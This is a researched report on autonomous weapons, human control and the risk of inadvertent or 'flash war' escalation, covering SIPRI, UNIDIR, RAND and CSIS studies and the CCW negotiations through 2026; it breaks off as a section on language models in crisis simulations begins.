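# Autonomous Weapons, Escalation and Strategic Stability: Research by SIPRI, UNIDIR and RAND

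## The researchers, their question and their terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Military planners value such weapons partly for their speed, since sensors and software can detect, track and fire at an object before a person has understood what is on the screen. Since the mid-2010s, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the American research organisation RAND have studied whether people can still control weapons that act faster than people can decide, and whether such weapons could start a war that nobody wanted or widen one that had already begun.

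*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak, Robert Button and colleagues at RAND (2020), treats the second question as a problem of deterrence, the effort to dissuade an opponent from acting. Deterrence has so far meant people trying to dissuade other people. Wong and colleagues ask what changes when each side makes some of its decisions at machine speed, faster than a person can assess and approve them. The worry also covers decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons but organise information, predict events or recommend actions, leaving the decision to a person. That person may accept the system's output without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

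### Three institutes and their paymasters

SIPRI has about 100 people in Stockholm, who use open sources to study conflict, armaments and arms control. It began in 1966 after a decision by the Swedish Parliament, and SIPRI says a substantial part of its income still comes from an annual grant from the Swedish government. The government added SEK 14 million for 2025, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025). Other foreign ministries and private foundations pay for particular projects. SIPRI writes for policymakers, researchers, journalists and the interested public. Its main author on this subject is Vincent Boulanin, who led a 2017 survey of autonomy in existing weapons and worked on a 2020 report with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on how to limit autonomy in weapons.

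UNIDIR is an autonomous institution inside the United Nations. According to UNIDIR, the UN Secretary-General appoints its director, and a board with members from countries including China, India, Russia and the United States reviews its yearly work plan and budget. Its main readers are the diplomats of UN member states. It relies on voluntary contributions. According to UNIDIR's *Funding and support*, 44 donors gave USD 12 million in 2025, and they included all five permanent members of the Security Council, each a nuclear power.

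RAND is a nonprofit that grew out of a research project backed by the US Army Air Forces in 1946. It made its name partly with theories of how to deter nuclear war. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics, and its main client is the US government. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that federal agencies supplied 92% of its American contract and grant revenue in fiscal year 2025. RAND also runs four research centres for the government and lists the Pentagon as the sponsor of three.

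The difference in readers shows in the advice. SIPRI's 2017 survey ends with eight recommendations to diplomats. Wong and colleagues tell American planners to evaluate how far new systems and operating concepts could escalate a conflict, and to do so before those systems are in one. They also conclude that planning has not kept pace with the danger, which is hardly what a defence ministry pays to hear, and that counts somewhat in the finding's favour. (They recommend further research and more wargames as well, and those are things RAND sells.)

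### The talks in Geneva

Much of the SIPRI and UNIDIR work contributes to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that regulates weapons that states may consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. After three years of informal meetings, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, and SIPRI timed its survey to inform that group.

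The CCW and its expert group work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2017, 19 states wanted a pre-emptive ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that by November 2026 around 100 countries backed some kind of legally binding rules, a broader demand than a ban, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The 128 parties agreed to two more years of work but did not decide whether the result would be legally binding. Some states objected even to the word "negotiate", and the mandate uses the word "elaborating" instead, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

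### Autonomy and the loop

The trouble in Geneva comes partly from governments using the word "autonomous" for different things. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. To do this, the machine must be able to sense (collect and interpret data), decide (pass that interpretation through a control system) and act.

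None of this requires much intelligence. The simplest control system is a fixed rule, as in Boulanin and Verbruggen's example of a landmine that detonates if the weight on it falls between two set values. More complex systems hold a model of their environment, as a robot vacuum cleaner holds a map of the floor, and the most complex choose among actions based on a goal. Sensing is a weak point at every level, because computers recognise patterns mathematically and so make mistakes that no person would. In one experiment that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, researchers altered a photograph of a lion in a way the human eye could not detect, and the software labelled it a library.

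Governments define autonomous weapons in very different ways. Since 2012, the United States has defined them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Britain's 2017 definition required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", so a weapon could choose and hit its own targets and still not qualify. Two delegations can therefore both oppose autonomous weapons while objecting to almost none of the same weapons. The American definition is more useful for questions about speed because it depends on whether a person does anything between activation and attack.

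The most common way to describe that person's role is by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. For the American Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, the loop consists of detecting an object, classifying it as a threat, aiming and firing.

- With a **human in the loop**, the gun tracks the object and waits. It fires only after an officer approves.
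- With a **human on the loop**, the gun fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it.
- With a **human out of the loop**, the gun fires by itself and nobody is in a position to intervene.

One gun could work in all three ways, depending on how its makers design it and how its crew sets it. Engineers use the term "sliding autonomy" when a system can move between more and less human involvement as the mission, surroundings or rules change.

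An example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates how speed affects these categories. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on the radar 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If the officer needs 15 seconds to check the track and approve the shot, the gun has five seconds left to hit the missile, which is probably too few. So the crew move the officer from in the loop to on the loop. Now the gun fires after perhaps four seconds, and an officer who still needs 15 seconds to recognise, say, an airliner will be too late to veto the shot. Human supervision helps only if the person has enough time and information to act, which a label such as "on the loop" does not guarantee.

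### Which task is autonomous?

The loop terms also lead people to classify a weapon as a whole, when the human role differs from one part of it to another. SIPRI therefore took what it calls a functional approach, which identifies the tasks the machine performs by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen consider it imprecise, "if not meaningless", to treat autonomy as a general attribute of a system. Autonomy in some functions, such as navigation, raises no great ethical, legal or strategic concern, but autonomy in targeting does.

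A vehicle's overall autonomy doesn't show whether it uses force without a human decision. A drone may take off, fly a route and land with no pilot while a person picks every target. A tank with a full crew is less autonomous overall, but it may carry an active protection system, which shoots at incoming rockets by itself. The ICRC reasons similarly when it looks for autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets.

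The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had gone further in 2012, calling the attempt to define levels of autonomy a waste of time and money. It argued that people supervise every system to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous weapons, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors. That is true in a sense, but it settles little, because it leaves open what the person who switched on the ship's gun can still do 15 seconds later.

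SIPRI's first recommendation to the expert group was to stop discussing autonomous weapons as a general category and to discuss autonomy in weapon systems instead. This functional approach makes diplomats' work harder, because a treaty that bans a class of weapons has to define that class. States that want a prohibition can fairly object that the approach makes it harder to specify what is being regulated, and states that build the weapons can use the same complexity as a reason to wait. The approach still describes the machines more accurately, and it includes functions that a debate about targeting alone would miss, such as intelligence processing and coordination within swarms.

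### Three kinds of escalation

Loss of control matters most when it widens a conflict. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, defines nuclear escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict past what one or more parties see as a critical threshold, ending in the use of nuclear weapons. Like most of the literature, it distinguishes three ways in which escalation comes about, based on what the escalating side intended.

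Deliberate escalation is escalation that a state intends. For example, a government losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's offensive or force a settlement.

Escalation is inadvertent when one side deliberately does something that crosses its rival's threshold without expecting it to. Suppose an air force bombs a command post to weaken the enemy's air defences, and the enemy also directs part of its nuclear force from there. The enemy sees an attack on its nuclear deterrent, although the attackers intended a conventional strike.

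Accidental escalation comes from a mistake, a malfunction or an unauthorised act, for instance when an early-warning system falsely detects missiles and a government responds.

Autonomous weapons fit awkwardly into this scheme. If the ship's gun misidentifies an airliner as a missile, the escalation that follows is accidental. If it works as designed and shoots down a military aircraft that had come close only to send a message, the escalation is inadvertent, because the crew chose the automatic setting without foreseeing where it would lead. Better testing reduces malfunctions, but it does not help when the gun works correctly and its owners have misjudged the situation. Wong and colleagues are mainly concerned with inadvertent escalation when they warn about speed. They add that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting the signals rivals use to deter each other and, especially,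 to back down.

Thresholds also vary from state to state. China says it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States keep the option of using them first against a broad range of threats. Missiles fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan would arrive quickly, so leaders would have less time to find out whether an alarm is real.

### Why fear of attack creates pressure to attack

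Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's military forces and above all its nuclear forces and their command, endanger that ability. A state that doubts whether its weapons would survive may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles when its sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warheads land.

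The pressure to strike first builds up as follows between two nuclear-armed states, A and B.

1. A can retaliate after any attack, and B knows it. B has no reason to strike first, and A can afford to wait in a crisis, even through a false alarm.
2. B acquires better means of finding and destroying A's nuclear forces, or A comes to believe that it has.
3. A crisis breaks out. A now fears that an attack would leave it with little to retaliate with, so waiting has become dangerous. It can prepare to launch on warning, or it can strike B's nuclear forces while its own are intact.
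4. B can follow A's reasoning. The more B expects A to fire early, the stronger B's own reason to fire earlier still.

No one in this sequence wants a nuclear war at the outset. B's new technology doesn't have to work, because A's belief in it is enough to start the later steps. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe the third step similarly, saying that a state that believes a nuclear attack on it is imminent may see a pre-emptive strike on the opponent's nuclear forces as its best option.

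Pressure need not lead to war, however. If B's forces can survive a first strike, A still invites its own destruction by attacking, which is a powerful reason to hold back. A also has slower remedies in peacetime, such as hiding its launchers better or building more of them, and these lead to an arms race rather than a nuclear exchange. The argument implies a higher risk of war, but how large the risk is depends on how vulnerable the forces really are, what each side believes about them and how many minutes its leaders have to decide.

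### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers cannot observe a nuclear war between autonomous forces, so they use three kinds of indirect evidence. The first is surveys of weapons, such as SIPRI's 2017 dataset of 381 armed and unarmed military systems. Researchers can use these surveys to establish which functions machines already perform and where people remain involved. But the surveys rely on open sources, and researchers can infer little from a published capability about the setting a crew selects under fire.

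Researchers use wargames and simulations to put people or software into an invented crisis and record what they do. In RAND's wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One such result is enough to show that escalation can happen this way, and the players' reasoning can reveal dangers that nobody had listed beforehand. The result cannot show how likely escalation is, because the players were not risking real cities, and a different scenario, other players or looser rules might have led to another outcome.

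Strategic analysis, which often draws on workshops with experts, traces how one condition leads to another, as the four steps above do. It can show which assumptions an argument needs and where a policy might interrupt the sequence. But it relies on judgement, and experts may agree only because they have read the same theory. Past accidents offer a partial check, and Wong and colleagues suggest studying cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake. These cases come from conventional wars, and they reveal more about how a machine and its crew failed than about how a nuclear-armed rival would have responded.

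## What existing weapons do without a human decision, and how to limit it

Weapons that can find and attack targets without a human decision have existed for decades. American engineers invented the first automatic air-defence system during the Second World War, and the oldest model still in use when SIPRI surveyed such weapons in 2017, the Soviet S-75 Dvina, dates from 1957. In that survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen examined what these weapons could attack by themselves and what people still decided.

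### What SIPRI counted

They looked at weapons and unarmed military robots in use or under development in 12 arms-producing countries: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Their sources included industry guides, interviews, company websites and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system, which was often difficult, and colour-coded the information by reliability.

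A system qualified if it performed at least one function autonomously in any of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or with troops) and health management (refuelling itself, say, or detecting its own faults). By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. Mobility was the most common area, with 277 systems. Targeting came next, with at least 154, but only some of those could attack:

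- 49 could attack without the direct involvement of an operator.
- 50 found or tracked targets as an aid to an operator, who decided whether to fire.
- 31 also worked as aids, but open sources did not reveal whether they could attack by themselves as well.
- 24 were surveillance systems that passed on information about targets, and at least 23 of these carried no weapon.

So somewhere between 49 and 80 systems in the sample could attack without a human decision.

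These weapons used fairly crude software. Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s and compares what a sensor detects with a library of signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. It cannot learn new signatures once in use, and false detections rise sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. It also cannot tell whether civilians are standing next to the target. Machine learning might have improved recognition, but this use was still experimental in 2017, partly because engineers could not predict how a trained system would react to unfamiliar data.

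| Weapon type | SIPRI's count in 2017 | Usual targets | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | At least 89 countries owned automatic systems | Missiles, rockets, aircraft | An operator approves each launch, or watches and can abort |
| Active protection for vehicles | 17 models, 7 of them in use | Anti-tank missiles and rockets | The crew can switch the system off but has no time to approve a shot |
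| Robotic sentry guns | 3 models, 2 of them in use | People | An operator takes over once the gun detects someone |
| Loitering weapons able to attack alone | 4 operational models, all Israeli | Mainly radars | None after launch in autonomous mode; 3 of the 4 also have a mode with human approval |

Boulanin and Verbruggen's main finding was that weapons able to attack by themselves were mostly defensive. They worked under human supervision, and their users meant them to fire without a human decision only when an attack left people too little time to respond. The exception was the loitering weapon, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into it. Israel developed the first one, the Harpy, to destroy enemy radars. People choose the area, flight time and type of target beforehand, but the weapon selects the particular radar.

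Armed forces were also more cautious than the technology required. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect, warn and shoot people by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire, and by its account every customer uses that mode. The United States, Britain and Germany began work on autonomous loitering weapons but cancelled it, in part because of controversy over letting machines choose targets. Azerbaijan used the Harop, an Israeli loitering weapon, against Armenian forces in 2016, reportedly with an operator in control. These cases are encouraging evidence that armies wanted human control at the time, though changing a setting would still let the Super aEgis II fire by itself.

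SIPRI's dataset leaves out guided missiles and torpedoes, because mapping them would have been a study in itself. But Boulanin and Verbruggen describe one such missile, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, which an operator can send to search an area for armoured vehicles instead of aiming it at a chosen one. It was an operational offensive weapon that could select a target without human approval. SIPRI's main result, that loitering weapons were the only offensive exception, therefore applies only to the weapons it counted. The dataset also counts models, not how many of each an army owns.

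### What the drones in Ukraine have changed

The survey's description of offensive weapons is now more out of date than its description of defensive ones. In Ukraine both sides now use small attack drones with software that can lock on to a target and steer the last stretch without a pilot. The software's main purpose is to let a drone finish its attack after the enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. Under the American definition of an autonomous weapon, the decision that matters most is the choice of target. A person has made that decision if the pilot picks the target before the link fails, but not if the software picks it afterward. The same drone might do either, depending on its software.

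It is hard to establish how often software chooses the target. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say armies have used drones that can strike independently in a few instances, but not widely. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that people remain in control for now, though very remotely. Even so, the UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, most of which were presumably controlled by people.

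Armed forces are also organising for more autonomy. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. The justification for autonomy has also shifted. A ship's gun fires by itself because the incoming missile is seconds away. A loitering weapon such as the Harpy NG can stay in the air for nine hours, which gives a person ample time to look at a picture and decide, but the weapon may have no connection to that person.

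### When there is no time to approve

Speed is a strong argument for automating defence, and it gets stronger as the number of incoming missiles grows. In an example with invented numbers, 12 missiles approach a ship at 300 metres a second, and its radar detects them all at 20 kilometres. They will arrive in about 67 seconds (20,000 divided by 300). One operator needs 10 seconds to check each missile and approve a shot, so approving all 12 takes 120 seconds. By the time the missiles arrive, the operator has approved shots at only six.

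A second operator would cut the work to 60 seconds, leaving about seven seconds for the last interceptors to launch and reach their targets, which is probably not enough. If the crew set the system to fire by itself, a single operator would have an average of five and a half seconds per track to notice a problem and stop the launch. Actual systems are fast enough to make this a realistic worry. Britain's Rapier took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, and the Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

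Numbers like these explain why navies bought automatic defences and why few governments object to them.

### How supervision failed in 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system is the best-known example. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Ten days later, a Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. People were supervising the Patriots in both cases.

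John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, studied the incidents for the US Army. In *Patriot Wars* (Center for a New American Security, 2017), he attributes them to crews trusting the software too readily, which he thinks the Army had more or less taught them to do. The designers had automated most of the work and left people to watch for rare errors, which people do badly. Training consisted largely of drills, so crews learned the firing procedure better than they learned when to doubt what the screen showed.

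This is automation bias, and even a diligent operator can show it. An operator who has seen the software be right hundreds of times has good reason to believe it the next time. Overriding it takes effort, and with seconds left, accepting its classification can look like the responsible choice, because hesitating could kill everyone at the base if the track is a real missile.

Even accurate software can badly mislead a crew when there are few real threats. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that friendly aircraft make 10,000 flights past a battery while the enemy fires 10 missiles. If the software recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it will raise 20 alarms, 10 of them for friendly aircraft. An operator who has heard that the software is 99.9% accurate on aircraft would be unlikely to guess that half the alarms are false. The skies over Iraq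 in 2003 were closer to this case than to the massed attack for which the Army had bought the Patriot.

Human supervisors can also fail by trusting a system too little. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, who were under stress and expected an attack, believed it was a descending warplane. More trust in the system would have saved the airliner, though less would probably have saved the Tornado, and merely requiring a person to watch the screen would not have prevented either loss.

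### Three ways to keep control

Supervision is fragile, so SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in 2019 to consider what else people can control. The resulting report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), identifies the core problem as what triggers the weapon. A soldier who fires a rifle chooses the target and the moment, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when, because its surroundings trigger the attack.

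A weapon can be unpredictable even if its software is simple and works perfectly. Suppose a weapon is programmed to attack any radar that transmits on certain frequencies. The programmer doesn't know what will be next to the radar when the weapon attacks. Weapons that keep learning after activation are even harder to predict.

This is a legal problem because the law of war requires people to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. A house stops being a lawful target when enemy soldiers leave it, but a stored target profile does not change. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage also requires a value judgement that nobody knows how to reduce to sensor readings. Some of the workshop's participants thought better technology might one day overcome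 these difficulties, while others thought the law demands human judgement however good the technology becomes. In practice, both groups agreed on three types of control.

**Control over the weapon's parameters** limits what it may attack, where and for how long, and includes ways to deactivate it. Users of the Harpy, for example, can restrict it to radars, confine it to an area behind enemy lines and shorten its flying time, and it destroys itself if it finds no target. A one-hour search leaves much less time for circumstances to change than a nine-hour search.

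**Control over the environment** keeps civilians and the weapon apart. This matters most for a sentry gun such as the Super aEgis II, which detects people by heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. Placing the gun on a fenced and mined border strip with clear warnings removes much of the danger to civilians. On a city street, they would have no such protection, whatever the gun's settings.

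**Control through human supervision** lets a person watch the weapon and intervene. The operator of a Harop in supervised mode sees its sensor feed and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. This lets the operator notice something the programmers didn't anticipate, such as a school bus, which isn't possible with the other two types of control.

Active protection systems on tanks have to react in fractions of a second, and one German model needs less than a millisecond. Nobody can supervise a decision that short. This affects the combined approach that Boulanin and colleagues recommend less, because people can also set parameters and prepare the environment in advance. The Phalanx gun engages only objects heading for the ship within a set range of speeds, which its crew can adjust. Israel's Trophy, when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, reportedly shuts down if it loses contact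 with its operator. An army can also keep its infantry away from tanks whose defences fire explosive rounds, a hazard that long discouraged the US military from buying them.

However, this approach restricts where and how an army can use these weapons. The less a person can intervene, the tighter the limits on the weapon and on where it is used need to be. Enemies will sometimes fight among civilians, and an army that needs to use a fast, loosely constrained weapon in a city cannot meet all three requirements through paperwork.

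These controls derive mainly from law that protects civilians. They were not designed to prevent the inadvertent escalation that worries RAND's researchers, and they may do nothing to stop it.

### Does earlier control count?

In *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (2020), UNIDIR researchers Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli question the emphasis on the moment a weapon is launched. They follow the whole military targeting process, in which people set objectives, study and approve targets, choose weapons, plan the mission and assess the result. In their view, human control is spread over many people and may begin long before the launch. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a set of coordinates often never sees the target and relies on decisions others made days earlier. Asking only whether the pilot has control would miss most of the decisions that determine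 who is killed.

The ICRC accepts that earlier decisions matter but denies that they can replace control when a force uses the weapon. It reasons that the legal duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out a particular attack. A programmer who wrote a target profile two years earlier knew nothing about that attack. Boulanin and colleagues consider that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, since from then on everything in its area that fits the profile is in danger. On this view, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies while the weapon is still searching.

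UNIDIR better describes how armies work, but the ICRC has the better argument about what the law requires. How far their positions conflict depends on how long the planners' assumptions stay true. A Phalanx crew that turns on the automatic setting with a missile inbound makes its judgement perhaps a minute before the shot, so little will have changed. A planner who sends out a loitering weapon for nine hours relies on information about the area that could be badly out of date by the end.

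Some controls have to be built in early, because an operator cannot add an abort button to a weapon that lacks one. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want governments to apply criteria for human control when they research, develop and acquire weapons. SIPRI addressed procurement again in a February 2026 report. Buyers have some power over design, since DODAAM added a password after its customers asked for safeguards.

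### What states will agree to

Diplomats have moved towards the same idea but have not agreed on what it requires. In 2019 the CCW's expert group endorsed 11 guiding principles, including one that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The group's later drafts call for "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Unlike a single rule for all weapons, this wording allows different levels of control for a ship's gun and a loitering weapon, but it also lets a government declare that its own context requires very little control. Limits on area, duration and target type would make the phrase more specific, and SIPRI's work on these limits is its most useful contribution to the negotiations.

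In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Such resolutions are not binding, but the vote showed that few governments would openly oppose the effort. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a legally binding treaty by 2026. Before the CCW's Review Conference that November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots counted the supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

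The 98 supporters were not enough because the CCW decides by consensus. Stanciuc recounts that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Several states that wanted a treaty softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

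At about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, they agreed to two more years of work but left open whether the result would be legally binding. The expert group is due to report in 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law of war already forbids and which it permits subject to regulation.

ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds, who supports binding rules, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, and that better technology cannot fix this. She also pointed out that a machine, unlike a commander, cannot answer for a violation of the law. Other supporters fear that cheap autonomous weapons will soon reach criminals and armed groups, and that rules will be much harder to introduce once the weapons are common.

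The states that oppose binding limits are mostly those that build the weapons, and they want more freedom to develop them. No government wants to give up a capability that its rivals may keep. These states also have substantive arguments. The United States and Russia have long maintained that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and American delegates have argued that more precise weapons could spare civilians. A badly drafted ban might also prohibit the defences that protect ships from missiles. These are good reasons for careful drafting, and they support limits on use better than they support having no binding limits. The Patriot cases are evidence against relying on general principles alone, since nobody in those crews thought it was acceptable to shoot down an ally.

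Farge reports that some observers and former military officials now suggest negotiating outside the CCW. Russia could not veto a treaty made elsewhere, but the treaty would not bind Russia or any other arms producer that did not join.

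## Wargames and simulations of escalation at machine speed

Two automated forces might start a battle before anyone on either side had decided to fight. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine a political crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react within a split second, because a swarm that waited for a person's approval might not survive an attack. If one swarm mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fired, the other would detect a real attack and fire back, starting a battle within seconds of the sensor error.

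Other writers call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010. High-speed trading programs helped make share prices collapse that day, until "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that rival states have no circuit breaker, because no authority stands above them to enforce one. A SIPRI essay on interacting AI agents has since raised a version of the same worry.

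### What a flash war would need

In a harmless case from 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon up to $23.7 million. To take invented numbers, suppose program A always charges 30% more than B, and B always charges 1% less than A. Each round multiplies the price by about 1.29 (1.30 × 0.99), so a $100 book costs more than $1 million after 37 rounds, though neither program has malfunctioned. If B undercut A by 30% instead, the price would fall by 9% each round. The outcome depends on how the two rules combine, so neither seller can predict it from its own program alone.

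Autonomous weapons could behave similarly. An exchange of fire dies out if each side responds with less force than it received, and grows if each responds with more. Armed forces cannot test beforehand how their software will interact with the enemy's.

A flash war therefore needs several conditions at once:

- Both sides have automated forces. Altmann and Sauer do not expect this kind of escalation when only one side has them.
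- The forces are close enough to threaten each other within seconds.
- Their software may fire on signs of an attack without a person's approval.
- Each response provokes another that is at least as strong.
- Nothing ends the exchange early, whether a person, a limit in the software or a lack of ammunition.

Even then, the result is a battle. It becomes a war only if governments keep fighting once they learn what happened.

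Governments could remove some of these conditions, for example by keeping swarms apart. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to do this but doubt that any state with the weapons would accept the loss of capability. Armed forces also have their own reason for caution, since weapons that react too fast for people to stop can destroy their own side's units. But competition discourages such caution. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that a rival more willing to delegate authority to machines might force the United States to reconsider its own restraint.

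The mechanism is plausible, but Altmann and Sauer support it mainly with cases from markets, where people could intervene. They also cite Cold War false alarms, including one set off by sunlight on clouds. People caught those errors because they often had 10 to 30 minutes to check before the supposed missiles would have landed.

### Escalation in RAND's game

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame of a conventional conflict in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players could choose how autonomously their systems would act, and they changed these settings to signal resolve and commitment.

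A government that hands its weapons over to software sends a convincing signal that it is ready to fight, because it has given up some of its chances to hold back. That loss also makes the signal dangerous, as does removing the person who might have caught a false alarm. The rival may never notice the signal, however. Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomous and remotely controlled weapons can look identical from the outside, and that the difference may be little more than a checkbox on a screen.

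The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that an attack on a crewed ship kills people, which puts more pressure on their government to respond. But RAND also inferred from the game that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not make a commitment to defend an ally look weaker.

RAND's researchers drew wider conclusions from this wargame and deterrence theory. They inferred that widespread autonomy could make crises less stable and that the mix of people and machines on each side could affect how a conflict escalates. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, lists the new combinations: people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring each other.

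De-escalation may suffer most. Suppose a warship turns away slowly to show that its captain wants to end a confrontation. An officer on the other side might understand the gesture, but software that tracks only range, speed and heading might record a target that is still within reach. This is a reasonable worry about machines that lack political context, but it is a prediction, not a result of the game.

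### The military price of human control

If speed is dangerous, armed forces could keep a person at the controls. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) tested what disadvantage that might bring in a ground battle. The RAND team adapted a commercial tabletop game in which a company of American troops, typically 100 to 200 soldiers, fights a Russian one. Participants played a baseline game and then a game with AI, in which some robotic combat vehicles were fully autonomous and others had remote operators.

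The remotely operated vehicles had clear, easily exploited disadvantages compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles. The rules included countermeasures such as jamming, which can cut an operator's link to a vehicle. Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait.

This weakness therefore came from controlling a vehicle from a distance. The crewed vehicles also had people in control but did not share it. An army that fears jamming can put soldiers back inside and risk their lives, or it can let software take over when the link fails, as drone makers have done in Ukraine. Commanders will be tempted to choose the second option.

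One game of each type is too few to establish how large the disadvantage is. The result also depends partly on the rules the researchers set for how vulnerable each vehicle would be. Tarraf and colleagues present the method mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to work out together what a new system must be able to do.

### Do people escalate when a rival has AI?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticised earlier games on AI and escalation for illustrating hypotheses without testing them. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes an attempt to test hypotheses through a randomised experiment in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience.

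The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a territorial dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received intelligence about Purple State's AI capabilities, and the other did not know what those capabilities were. Everything else was the same for both groups, including Purple State's moves. These followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a crisis to limited strikes on Orange State and then to conventional strikes across the region.

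The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses, in how forceful their early responses were, in what they targeted or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the third round, however, the players who lacked information chose more aggressive conventional attacks. Some argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or striking hard to make the enemy stop. CSIS suggests that states might take risks just to find out what a rival's AI can do.

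CSIS considers the overall result evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. But the sample was too small to give much confidence that the groups behaved similarly. An experiment would need about 95 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, for example, escalation rates of 40% and 60%, and CSIS had around 15. The one significant difference also needs to be replicated, because a study that makes six comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has roughly a one in four chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck.

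More importantly, the experiment did not test a flash war. People made all of Green State's decisions, with time to discuss them, and no automated forces reacted to each other. CSIS argues that senior leaders are unlikely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That's probably true, but in Altmann and Sauer's scenario a commander only has to permit a swarm to defend itself.

Some players who knew about Purple State's AI wanted to attack the systems that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis down and make it harder for Purple State to retaliate at machine speed. Purple State might well have seen such an attack as preparation for something larger.

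### Language models as leaders

Experiments with language models test another part of RAND's concern, whether machines judge a crisis badly. They do not test the effects of speed, because the models take turns and each turn may represent a whole day.

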